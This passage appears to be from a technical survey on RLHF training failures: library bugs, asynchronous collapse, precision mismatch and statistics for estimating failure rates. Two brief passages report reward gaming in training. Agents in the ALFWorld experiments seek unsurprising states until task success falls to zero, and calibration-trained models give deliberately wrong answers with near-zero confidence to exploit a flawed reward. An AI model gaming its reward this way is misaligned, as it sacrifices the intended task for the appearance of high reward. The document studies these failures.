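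The failures in this audit are single answers or tasks. A run can lose 5% of its rollouts and still produce a good model, so the audit doesn't directly measure how many runs fail. It does show why published logs may not be enough to count failed runs. If the software never recorded that the grader crashed 3,000 times, nobody can tell afterwards whether the method was weak or the grader was broken.

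### Two bugs that weakened published baselines

Silent errors can also mislead a whole line of research. Several groups had proposed ways to mix supervised and reinforcement learning instead of doing one after the other, and reported better math results than with the standard order. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (April 2026), Limozin, Durech and colleagues traced much of that advantage to bugs in the software behind the standard baseline. The bugs affected supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

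The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training across many graphics cards. To save memory, a program can process a batch in small pieces, add up the gradients, and then update the model once. It can also keep the optimizer in the computer's ordinary memory instead of on the graphics card. When users combined the two, DeepSpeed sent the optimizer the gradients from only the first piece. With eight pieces per batch, for instance, seven-eighths of the data had no effect, but training still finished and the loss still went down.

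The other bug was that OpenRLHF averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged those averages. If one batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1, the average over all tokens is 1.1. OpenRLHF's method gives 1.5, because each token in the first batch counts nine times as much as each token in the second. Pretraining code often uses this shortcut safely, because it packs every batch to the same length.

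Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs one at a time and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model with three seeds for each version. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

| Supervised training software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed's optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed | 53.8 |

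The gain of 5.7 points is well beyond chance, since scores varied by less than a point between seeds. The match with verl is also reassuring because verl's supervised training code is independent. The comparison with mixed methods was lopsided because the DeepSpeed bug lowered only the supervised baseline's scores, while the mixed methods ran in verl, which never had the bug. Once the supervised training was corrected, the standard order of supervised training followed by reinforcement learning scored 57.0 on a set of math benchmarks, against 53.2 for the best published mixed method.

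A low score alone wouldn't have revealed the bugs. One of the mixed-method papers had trained its supervised baseline with a learning rate ten times lower, among other differences. When Limozin and colleagues repeated that setup in verl, without the DeepSpeed bug, it also scored 48.3. Gradient size was a better clue, because the gradients were far smaller with the bug than in verl.

The damage carried over into reinforcement learning, which began and ended with a lower reward when it started from the badly trained model. Someone judging that run on its own might have concluded that reinforcement learning helps little, or that the model wasn't capable of more. Earlier papers had reported that Llama 3.1 8B couldn't follow the full instructions used with the Qwen model. After correct supervised training, it followed them without trouble.

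The DeepSpeed bug dates from September 2024, so it was in the code for a year and a half before this paper. TRL and Llama-Factory also use DeepSpeed, and anyone who ran them with the same memory-saving options could have been affected. DeepSpeed's maintainers have since accepted the fix. If a team published a result from that period using DeepSpeed, with the optimizer kept in CPU memory and the batches split, its supervised model may be worse than the method would normally produce.

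### One practitioner's record of broken runs

Most threads cover a single problem on a single day. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) is a book-length account of one practitioner's failures and what fixed them. It deals with training on one or a few graphics cards, using rewards that a program checks. It does not cover learned reward models, which caused so much trouble in 2023.

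The book has an index by symptom. If the reward stays at zero, the reader should check whether the program is extracting the model's answers correctly and whether the answers to each prompt get different scores. If the reward rises but test results fall, the reader should look at each part of the reward separately. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, the same pattern as over-optimization against a learned reward model, although here a program did the scoring.

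The book also warns about small tests. A ranking based on 36 examples changed when Verma extended the test to 500. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 examples and 2 with 500. Many "this setting fixed it" comments in trackers rest on less evidence than a 36-example test provides.

Verma's search agent, a model that looks things up before answering, went through five numbered versions while Verma worked on its stability. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two. A fix in the fourth wasn't enough, and in the fifth, entropy swung by smaller and smaller amounts. A failure rate of four in five would be misleading, because Verma made each version in response to the one before and stopped once something worked. Nearly any project run this way will end with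 several failures and one success. Verma also chose to write about runs that broke, and argues that papers have the opposite bias and mostly report the small fraction of runs that worked.

### Why reports don't add up to a failure rate

The number of reports about a library depends on how many people use it and how often they report failures, as well as on how often runs fail. Suppose library A has 60 reports of collapse from 60,000 runs, and library B has 6 from 600. The reports come to 0.1% of A's runs and 1% of B's, even though A has more of them. Both percentages would be too low if most people with a collapsed run change a setting and try again without reporting it. No library publishes a count of its users' runs, so we can't do this calculation with real numbers.

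Users rarely report successful runs in an issue tracker. The user who wrote that PPO "runs well" with an older Accelerate mentioned this only because it had failed before. A single bug can also produce several reports, as when six users reported the verl tokenization problem. Silent errors are probably underreported because, unlike crashes, they go unnoticed unless a user realizes that a finished model is worse than it should be.

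Issue trackers also contain reports from both experienced engineers and people trying RLHF for the first time. In *TRL loss blowing up*, RajSang was training a summarization model with a ROUGE-based reward when the loss exploded and the output turned to gibberish. RajSang said they were new to the field, and a Hugging Face developer asked for a small example that reproduced the problem. The cause could be a bug, a bad setting or a misunderstanding, and a search for "gibberish" would count all three equally.

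Researchers who study software bugs have ways to deal with some of this. In *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) examined DeepSpeed and two similar libraries, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI. They took only closed issues that developers had labelled as bugs and linked to an accepted fix, which left 308. Two researchers developed the categories from 40% of the sample, then sorted the rest independently in four rounds. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), started at 0.5 and rose above 0.9 after they discussed their disagreements with a third researcher.

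That first score shows that two specialists often disagreed at first, even with written categories, so one person's tally of "instability" in a tracker may be unreliable.

Crashes, incorrect results and failed installations were the most common problems. One of the incorrect results came from a Colossal-AI bug that loaded the same prompts repeatedly while training appeared to run normally. The selection rule would correctly exclude the zero-loss question and the prime-rl false alarm, but it would also exclude *Unstable PPO training*, an unresolved issue that may have involved a real bug. A sample of fixed bugs is useful for learning what goes wrong in the code, but it leaves out the failures that no one could explain.

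Even careful counts depend heavily on each project's habits. Yu and colleagues found 168 bugs in DeepSpeed and 9 in Megatron-LM, but this doesn't show that DeepSpeed is 19 times less reliable, because it had about three times as many stars on GitHub and the two teams may use the "bug" label differently. Errors in automated testing and release turned up only in Colossal-AI, because DeepSpeed files them under another label. In January 2025, contributors to TRL's tracker were discussing how to have a language model assign the labels, and a maintainer remarked that a wrong label was "not a big deal". That's reasonable for running a project, but a researcher who samples issues by label would need to check the labels.

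There doesn't seem to be a study of this kind for RLHF libraries. *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses a similar method, drawing on 951 Stack Overflow posts and material from GitHub and Hugging Face's forums, but it studies software for building agents that use language models. It took at most 100 closed issues from projects using any one library, which keeps the most popular library from dominating the sample. An RLHF version could do the same for TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and record whether each problem caused a crash, a collapse or a silent error. This would show which bugs are reported most often, but researchers would still have to launch a known number of runs to find out how often they fail.

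## Testing what makes a run collapse

A 50% failure rate can come from chance or from a bad setting. If a team launches ten runs with identical settings and five collapse, chance plays a part, and the team should budget for about two runs per usable model. But if the five collapsed runs all had the higher of two learning rates, repeating them wastes money, and a team that uses the lower rate may never see a collapse. Readers can't tell these cases apart in most accounts of unstable runs, because the researchers tried each setting once or changed several things together. Since 2025, several groups have run more controlled tests, changing one setting at a time, repeating runs with new seeds or breaking runs deliberately.

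Most of these tests use GRPO with rewards from a program that checks the answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.

Two of the causes these groups found also apply to PPO with a reward model: learning from answers from an outdated policy, and small mismatches between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. They apply because PPO uses the same probability ratio and clipping. Dividing by the group's standard deviation is specific to GRPO, although Dubois and colleagues had a similar problem when they normalized PPO's advantages over small minibatches. The tests are less useful for understanding over-optimization of a learned reward model, including the pattern collapse that Zheng and colleagues saw in a chat model.

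### Old answers and the learning rate

Generating answers takes much of the time in RLHF, and GPUs often sit idle until the longest answer in a batch is finished. Asynchronous training avoids this wait by using some GPUs to generate answers while others update the policy. The first group receives new weights only periodically, so the policy learns from answers generated by an older version of itself.

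In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how long this delay can get before training collapses. They trained the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 on 7,500 math problems and sent new weights to the cards writing the answers every S updates, where S was 8, 16 or 32. They tried four constant learning rates with each S, for twelve runs per model. Each update used 2,048 answers, eight to each of 256 problems. They counted a run as collapsed if its average training reward dropped abruptly and severely, and as stable if this hadn't happened by the time they stopped it.

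Nine of the twelve runs at each model size collapsed. The results were identical at both sizes and are shown here as the number of updates before collapse.

| Updates between new weights (S) | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on S multiplied by the learning rate η. Every run with a product of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed, and every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable. The time of the collapse depended only on the learning rate:

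$$t_{\text{collapse}} \approx \frac{3.2 \times 10^{-5}}{\eta}$$

Suppose a team uses S = 32 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Their product is 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the run collapses, after 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ / 2 × 10⁻⁷ = 160 updates. The team then halves the learning rate to 10⁻⁷. The product, now 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, is still too high, and the run collapses after 320 updates. If the team had planned to train for only 300, it would have recorded a success and concluded that the lower rate had prevented the collapse. Halving S to 16 as well would have prevented it, since that brings the product down to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

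A slightly lower learning rate would also have been enough to prevent the collapse. With S = 32 and a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, the 3B model trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing. For an unstable run with these settings, the formula predicts a collapse after 400 updates.

Song and colleagues explain the pattern by how far the policy moves. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so S × η is roughly how far the policy can get from the version that is writing its answers. Beyond a certain distance, training on old answers pushes the policy further in the direction it was already drifting, so the drift continues. The total distance then grows with the learning rate times the number of updates, until the policy reaches a region where its updates no longer help. This explanation fits the results, but the team hasn't yet tested it, for example by comparing updates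 from old and fresh answers at the same point in training.

The collapse times in the table are approximate. The team could date a collapse only to one of the points where the answer-writing cards received new weights, so every time is a multiple of S. If the constant were 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, the runs would collapse after 30, 60, 150 and 300 updates, and every entry in the table would be the same. The constant also varies between setups. Qwen3-8B, which the team trained on a different set of math problems with S = 16, took twice as many updates to collapse at each learning rate. Another team would therefore have to find its own threshold with a few trial runs.

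To test whether collapse depended on the random seed, Song and colleagues repeated the 3B runs at S = 32 with three seeds, using the four learning rates that had led to collapse and four lower ones. At each of the higher rates, all three runs collapsed in the same batch of answers, while all the runs at the lower rates stayed stable for 500 updates. Reducing the learning rate by 20%, from 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁸, was enough to prevent collapse with all three seeds.

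This is the best evidence so far that the settings can almost entirely determine whether a run collapses. We can therefore learn very little about how often training fails from the nine collapses in twelve runs. Half of the team's runs would have collapsed if it had tested only S = 8, and all of them if it had tested only S = 32.

The result doesn't conflict with the mixed outcomes of Huang and colleagues' 1B summarization policies. Song and colleagues' seeds changed only the order of the problems and the random sampling of answers, whereas Huang and colleagues' seeds also changed the reward model, so each of their four runs was trained on a slightly different objective.

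### Predictable failures from the reward

The reward can also make failure nearly certain. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models to do household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. The agent gets 10 points for completing a task and nothing for failing, so it learns slowly. Wang tried to speed up learning by giving it a small extra reward for getting better at predicting what it would see next.

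All eleven runs that kept both this extra reward and GRPO's standard normalization collapsed, across several model sizes and group sizes. In the household game, the agents learned to stay in situations where nothing surprising happened, so their predictions became perfectly accurate and their success rate fell to zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes the collapse. When every attempt in a group fails the task, the attempts differ only in small rewards, such as the prediction reward, and the division scales these differences up to full-sized advantages. Shrinking the prediction reward doesn't help, because the standard deviation shrinks with it. Wang tried three reward sizes over a tenfold range, and the agents collapsed every time. When Wang removed only the division, the success rate recovered to 51.6%, about the same as the 49.5% for an agent with no prediction reward.

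In these runs, the settings determined whether the agent collapsed, but not exactly when. Success reached zero at step 85 with groups of 4 attempts, step 135 with groups of 8, and step 80 with groups of 16, which follows no obvious pattern.

Sometimes a flaw in the reward is visible before training starts. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer a question and state their confidence c, from 0 to 1. One possible scheme gives −(1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 averages −0.21. It could score almost 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting a confidence near 0. In the paper's experiments, models learned to do this on some questions when the reward had this kind of flaw. Adding one point for each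 correct answer removes the incentive, because the model that reports 0.7 then averages 0.49.

### When seeds end in different places

Luck played a much larger part in another of Wang's experiments, which taught the model to make good predictions through ordinary supervised training alongside GRPO instead of rewarding them. With the 4B model, none of the ten completed runs in the household game collapsed. With the 8B model, three runs that differed only in their random seed ended very differently.

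One run fell to zero success by step 20 and stayed there for the remaining 130 steps. Another dropped to zero between steps 20 and 30 but recovered without intervention and ended at 85.0%, compared with 45.0% for plain GRPO. The third reached 71.9%, ahead of all the others at that point, then collapsed at around step 85. The best run would have counted as a failure if training had stopped at step 30, and the third would have counted as a success if it had stopped at step 80.

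The settings still mattered. When Wang halved the weight on the supervised training and reran a seed that had collapsed, the agent reached 65.1%. Training on shuffled predictions, which no longer matched the situation, also went well. So with the full weight and unshuffled predictions, it seems that chance could decide whether the 8B model collapsed. Three seeds are too few to say how often it would.

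Batch size may help explain why results varied across seeds here but were consistent in the math experiments. Wang's agents learned from 32 attempts per step, while Song and colleagues used 2,048 answers per update. An average over 32 attempts is much noisier, so a few lucky or unlucky ones can push the policy in a new direction. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the tasks and models also differed. If it's right, small academic runs will look more random than large ones, even when both have the same underlying problem.

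The two sets of results are compatible. Settings far from a threshold can determine the outcome of every run, while chance can determine whether a run collapses when the settings are near one. A reader can't tell from a single collapse which situation the team was in. Repeating the run with the same settings would help, but few teams pay to repeat a run that has just failed.

### How rounding errors affect training

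Most current projects generate answers with a fast program such as vLLM and update the policy with a different one. Both programs should give every token the same probability when they load the same weights, but the probabilities differ slightly even when the policy is fully up to date. This is called training-inference mismatch. Song and colleagues' runs also used two programs, so they probably had some mismatch.

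The differences between the two programs start with rounding. To save memory and time, both usually do much of their arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit number format with a very wide range but low precision. The next number after 1 in BF16 is about 1.0078, so 1 + 0.003 rounds back to 1. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of addition. A program that adds 0.003 to 1 three times, rounding after each step, still has 1 at the end. A program that adds the three small numbers first gets 0.009, and 1 + 0.009 rounds to 1.0078. The two programs do their sums in different orders, and the resulting differences build up through the model's layers.

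The differences then distort the probability ratio ρ, much as leaving dropout on does. If the two programs' log-probabilities for a token differ by 0.25, the ratio is e^0.25, or about 1.28, when it should be 1 because the policy hasn't changed.

Finally, clipping acts on this false ratio. With the usual limit of 1.2, a good token with a ratio of 1.28 gets no update from this answer, because the algorithm treats it as if training had already made it 28% more likely. The algorithm also skips a bad token whose ratio is below 0.8, as if training had already discouraged it enough.

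### A change of number format

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argued that BF16 itself was the root of the problem. FP16, an older 16-bit format, covers a narrower range of sizes but is eight times as precise. The next number after 1 that FP16 can represent is about 1.001.

One test of reliability used 1,460 problems from a standard math set, all of which a 1.5B model solved between 20% and 80% of the time before training. Since the model could already solve each problem some of the time, a sound training method should bring its accuracy on them close to 100%. A method counted as reliable if it passed a high threshold, such as 95%.

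Plain GRPO failed the test with BF16. Its accuracy peaked at 73% in the verl library and 84% in the Oat library, then fell. A correction that reweights individual tokens raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but those runs also collapsed. A stricter correction that can discard whole answers prevented collapse, but learning was slow and accuracy reached only 95%. When Qi and colleagues switched both programs to FP16, training was stable, accuracy approached 100%, and the differences between algorithms nearly disappeared.

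If an older comparison of several algorithms in BF16 found one more stable, the difference may therefore reflect how well each one tolerates rounding errors. The gap between verl and Oat is another reason not to combine runs from different libraries.

Qi and colleagues also changed the precision of the two programs separately. When they kept BF16 for training and used 32-bit numbers to write the answers, the run was stable, but writing took almost three times as long. So BF16 training can work if the answer-writing program is precise enough, although the extra time makes this impractical for large runs.

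### Clipping as the cause

Hugging Face ran into a related problem while testing new asynchronous code for its TRL library. *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes training a 0.6B model on a very easy task, writing short answers. The reward was minus the number of tokens, so the best policy was to stop immediately. With the default settings, the model didn't learn this in 100 steps.

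| Training software | Answer-writing software | Learning rate | Did the model learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| 32-bit | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| BF16 calculations, 32-bit weights | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| BF16 calculations and weights | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| FP16 | FP16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |

The run in the first row failed because the training software's results differed from the answer-writing software's, even though the training software was more precise. The run in the fifth row failed for a separate reason. BF16 numbers near 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart, so an update of 0.000001 to a weight of that size is rounded away and the weight never changes.

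Hugging Face then tested why the disagreement in the first row stopped the model from learning. At step 3, when the policy had barely changed, the algorithm was already clipping 13.5% of tokens, compared with 1.0% when the formats matched. When the developers kept the mismatch but widened the clipping limit so far that no tokens were clipped, the model learned normally. It also learned when they left clipping on but calculated the ratio in BF16 to match the answer-writing software. These tests are strong evidence that false clipping caused this failure.

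The failed run was stable but didn't improve. Its average answer stayed close to 100 tokens, while the successful BF16 run's fell to about 20. In a log, the failure would look like the result of a weak method or a badly chosen reward, and someone counting collapses would miss it.

### A test without mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) takes a more direct approach and removes the mismatch altogether. It introduces VeXact, an answer-writing program that does the same arithmetic as the training software, in the same order, so the two programs' probabilities match to the last bit. Any difference between a VeXact run and an ordinary vLLM run must then come from the change of program.

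The first comparison of vLLM and VeXact used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch. With a 30B Qwen3 model, the vLLM run improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.753. False clipping can't explain the difference, because REINFORCE has no clipping.

The researchers then used GRPO with a 1.7B model. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. They repeated the comparison with two more seeds and reached the same conclusion.

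Libraries can get a token's old probability in two ways, and neither prevented the problem. In the run that collapsed to zero, the training software had recalculated the old probabilities, so they didn't quite match the ones used to write the text. The researchers also tried using vLLM's probabilities. This makes the ratio more accurate, but the update still improves the model as the training software calculates it, which differs slightly from the model that writes the next answers. In a short test on grade-school math, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update, compared with none under VeXact. In the main experiment, the reward dropped to about 0.4.

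### Where the explanations conflict

The three groups agree that the mismatch can ruin a run, but they disagree about why and about what to do. Qi and colleagues blame BF16's rounding, while Hugging Face blames clipping, at least for its own failed run. VeXact removes the mismatch by making both programs do the same calculations, which suggests that imprecise numbers do little harm as long as the rounding errors match.

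Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the experiments. Hugging Face's runs lasted 100 steps on a trivial task, long enough for false clipping to stop the model from learning but perhaps too short for other damage to build up. The REINFORCE run with vLLM looked healthy for 280 steps. Turning off clipping fixed Hugging Face's example, but it might only delay trouble in a longer run. Hugging Face ranks this fix fourth of five and warns that it could cause instability on harder tasks.

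The default recommendation is more questionable. Hugging Face advises most users to calculate in BF16 in both the training and generation programs and keep the weights in 32-bit, because this worked in its test. But using BF16 in both programs led to collapse in Qi and colleagues' longer runs, where the two programs rounded differently. A user who follows the advice may get through a short test and still see the run collapse later.

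FP16 is the best-supported practical fix, since Hugging Face also lists it first. It isn't suitable for everyone, because the largest number it can represent is about 66,000, and values in very large models may exceed that. Qi and colleagues think engineers can solve this, but the largest dense model they tested had 14 billion parameters.

Corrections to the algorithm may also work better than Qi and colleagues' tests suggest. They tested two methods separately: limiting the influence of individual tokens and discarding whole answers. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports that combining the two came close to the VeXact run. The researchers could judge this because they had a run without mismatch for comparison, which most teams don't have.

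The most useful measurement in a log is the gap between the two programs' probabilities, which grew before every collapse in Qi and colleagues' experiments. The KL divergence between the policy before and after an update was much less helpful. In the VeXact researchers' GRPO run with recalculated probabilities, it stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward fell by half. If a published log omits the gap, readers usually can't rule out mismatch as the cause of a collapse.

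### Deliberately broken runs

Researchers can also study failures by causing them. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, created a collection of runs called RFT-FaultBench to test whether software can recognize a failing run from its training measurements. They trained models on an arithmetic task with the OpenRLHF library and added faults during training. The 16 types of fault included inflated rewards, empty answers, repeated text, a sudden rise in KL divergence and broken tool calls.

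The collection has 768 runs with an added fault and 11 normal ones. Each type of fault has 20 runs where it is fairly obvious and 28 where it is weaker, comes and goes, or starts late. After each run, a program checked whether the fault had produced its expected effect, and the team kept only the runs that passed.

Zhang and colleagues then built a detector that uses measurements such as reward, KL divergence and answer length. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults that the detector catches, was 87.96% on the obvious faults and 73.88% on the subtle ones. Naming the type of fault was harder, with scores of 85.51% on the obvious faults and 42.16% on the subtle ones. An automatic repair system improved 46.25% of the cases it tried to fix.

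So a program can often detect that something is wrong, but it usually can't identify the fault when it is subtle. This fits a case in VeXact, where a run degraded badly while its KL curve looked normal.

The detection scores are hard to translate to everyday training because F1 depends on the share of examples that are faulty. On all 779 runs, a detector that called every run faulty would score 99.3%. A team whose runs are mostly healthy would care more about false alarms, but the 11 normal runs are too few to measure the false alarm rate well, since a single false alarm would change it by 9 percentage points.

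The researchers chose how many faults to add to RFT-FaultBench, so the share of faulty runs, nearly 99%, isn't a failure rate. They also used the same number of runs for each type of fault, so the collection doesn't show whether empty answers are more common than broken tool calls. They dropped the runs where a fault had no clear effect, which removed the cases in which training withstood the fault. The 11 normal runs are little help because they average only 20 recorded training steps, too few to show a problem like the one in the vLLM run with REINFORCE, where deterioration didn't start until step 280.

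## Calculating a failure rate from published runs

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, and most accounts of unstable RLHF training include neither number. Huang and colleagues report both for their summarization reproduction, so it is the best example to use here. The steps are to define failure, decide what counts as one attempt, list every attempt, count the failures, calculate an interval, and then allow for unpublished attempts. The order matters because someone who already knows the results can often find a definition that gives the rate they expected.

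### Defining failure

Definitions of collapse differ most in how they classify runs that go wrong and then recover. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of robot control, counts collapse in four ways. In one run, success on a task fell below the threshold at iteration 160, recovered by 180 and was below it again at 200, the last check. That run collapsed if collapse means failing the last check, but not if it means failing two checks in a row. Another run stayed below the threshold from iteration 80 to 120 and then recovered, so it collapsed under the second definition but not the first.

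Measurement noise can also change whether a run counts as a failure. When the researchers scored one unchanged policy four times, the results ranged from 0.548 to 0.629. With a cutoff of 0.58, the policy would have passed twice and failed twice.

The cutoff matters much less when the results fall into separate groups. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight language models pretrained with the same recipe but different random seeds. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7 on unseen text (lower is better), while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Any cutoff between 19.7 and 21.6 gives three failures. The paper lists all eight models, so readers can check this count.

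This section counts a summarization run as failed if GPT-3.5 prefers the final policy's summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time, although that threshold is based on the results of these same runs.

### Choosing what to count

The failure rate depends on whether a reader counts runs, settings or whole projects. In the summarization reproduction, two of twelve runs failed (17%), both at the same one of three model sizes, so the rate per setting is 33%. The project produced good policies, so it counts as zero failures. The rate per run is useful for planning computer time, and the rate per project for judging whether a competent team will end up with a usable model.

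Logs don't always show clearly where one run ends and another begins. Training that stops and resumes can leave several entries in an experiment tracker, the software that records a project's runs. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) rightly treats such entries as parts of one run. Otherwise, a run with three interruptions would count as four successes.

Two launches with the same seed can be separate runs, because their outcomes can differ. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) studies world models, which learn to predict what will happen in an environment. In its experiments, training with one seed collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another.

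### Listing every run

Huang and colleagues' list of released models confirms that there were twelve policies, four at each of three sizes. Two of the twelve failed, both at the 1B size.

The twelve PPO runs are all the runs of the final recipe, but the project launched others. It needed extra runs to compare training with and without reward whitening, and the group presumably made trial runs while getting the pipeline to work.

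When a list includes runs whose outcome is unknown, a reader can still calculate lower and upper limits for the failure rate. Suppose a tracker shows 20 runs, of which 2 failed, 10 succeeded and 8 have no final evaluation. The failure rate is 10% if all eight unknown runs succeeded and 50% if they all failed.

The early part of a log is a poor guide to how an unfinished run would have ended, so predicting those outcomes is not a reliable way to narrow that range. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models and other forecasting methods could distinguish 100 failed training runs from 200 healthy ones before the failure happened. When the failure was 2% of the planned training away, the best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They did worse when the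 failure was 10% away.

### From a count to an interval

Two failures in four runs is an observed rate of 50%, but a true rate well above or below that could easily produce the same count. The exact 95% interval for k failures in n runs goes from p_low to p_high, where

$$P(X \ge k \mid n,\, p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le k \mid n,\, p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025$$

and X is the number of failures in n independent runs. If the true rate were about 7%, four runs would produce two or more failures only 2.5% of the time. If it were about 93%, they would produce two or fewer equally rarely. With no failures, the lower end is zero and the upper end is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025. For eight runs that is 1 − 0.025^(1/8), or 37%.

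| Summarization runs | Failures | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2 of 4 | 50% | 7% to 93% |
| 2.8B and 6.9B | 0 of 8 | 0% | 0% to 37% |
| All sizes | 2 of 12 | 17% | 2% to 48% |

The first row is compatible with almost any failure rate. The second is more informative, but it is still compatible with one in three larger runs failing.

The last row has a narrower interval than the first but is less useful, because the 17% depends on how the group divided its runs between model sizes. If the true failure rates were 50% at 1B and zero above it, ten runs at 1B and one at each larger size would give about five failures in twelve, or 42%, even though the method was the same.

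The evidence that model size affects the failure rate is thin. If two of the twelve runs had failed at random, there would be a 9% chance that both were 1B runs (6 of the 66 possible pairs). The 1B reward models were also weak, which is a separate reason to expect more failures at that size, so it makes sense to keep the rows apart. But the experiment alone doesn't prove that larger models fail less often.

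### Why twelve seeds aren't twelve independent tests of RLHF

The formula assumes that runs are independent. This is reasonable for predicting how often Huang and colleagues' 1B recipe would fail with new seeds, but not for RLHF in general, because all twelve runs used the same code, data, learning rate and family of pretrained models. If that learning rate happened to suit Pythia well, all twelve runs benefited.

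Results can vary much more between implementations of an algorithm than between seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) tested three implementations of TRPO, an algorithm that preceded PPO, on a simulated running robot. With the same network size and five runs each, the three averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points. Running the first implementation with more seeds would have made its average more precise but would not have shown how poorly the third performed.

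Runs that start from the same pretrained model can also share its weaknesses. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) studies a collapse during reinforcement learning in small artificial settings. The researchers repeated the training with new seeds from three pretrained models and got the same outcome 48 times. The token that each group of inputs collapsed onto was already fixed before reinforcement learning began.

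If we treat those as 48 independent results, the interval for how often the outcome occurs is 93% to 100%. If we treat them as three, one for each pretrained model, it is 29% to 100%. The wider interval is safer for predicting what a fourth pretrained model would do.

The twelve summarization runs are closer to one observation than to twelve as evidence about RLHF in general. A better estimate would need runs from many groups with different code and data, and it would have to account for similarities between runs from the same group, for example by resampling whole projects instead of single runs.

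### How few runs papers report

Researchers noticed the shortage of repeated runs in reinforcement learning well before RLHF became popular. Henderson and colleagues trained the running robot ten times with identical settings but different random seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed significantly in a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016). According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

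*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) found that small numbers of runs were still normal, partly because benchmarks now needed more compute. It argued that researchers who can't do more runs should at least report intervals instead of single averages.

The number of seeds used in language model training experiments still varies. The main results of *Outcome-Mass Alignment* come from one run each, all with seed 0, and an appendix adds some comparisons with two seeds. *PRIOR* (2026) repeats a comparison with three seeds. *SD-Search* (2026) uses five on a 3-billion-parameter model and calls that "a modest sample". Even if every run in a paper succeeds, so few runs can't rule out a high failure rate.

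| Runs, all successful | Highest failure rate in the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 12 | 26% |
| 36 | 10% |
| 72 | 5% |

Small samples can also lead groups to different conclusions when the underlying failure rate is the same. Suppose 30% of runs fail and many groups each launch five runs. About 17% of the groups will see no failures, and about 16% will see three or more. One group could honestly report that the method is stable while another reports that it usually fails.

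A rate of 30% is realistic for some tasks. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. About 30% of the runs failed on one task, swinging up a pendulum. Even with 100 runs, the confidence interval for that failure rate is about 21% to 40%. The networks were tiny and the rewards came from a simulator, so the figure doesn't carry over to RLHF.

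Their results also show how an average can hide failures. On the pendulum task, most runs did well and the rest scored near zero. As a simplified example, suppose 70 runs score 850 and 30 score 0. A paper would report the mean and standard deviation as about 595 ± 390. No run scored near that mean, and the range starts at 205, so it excludes every failed run. Readers need the individual scores to count failures.

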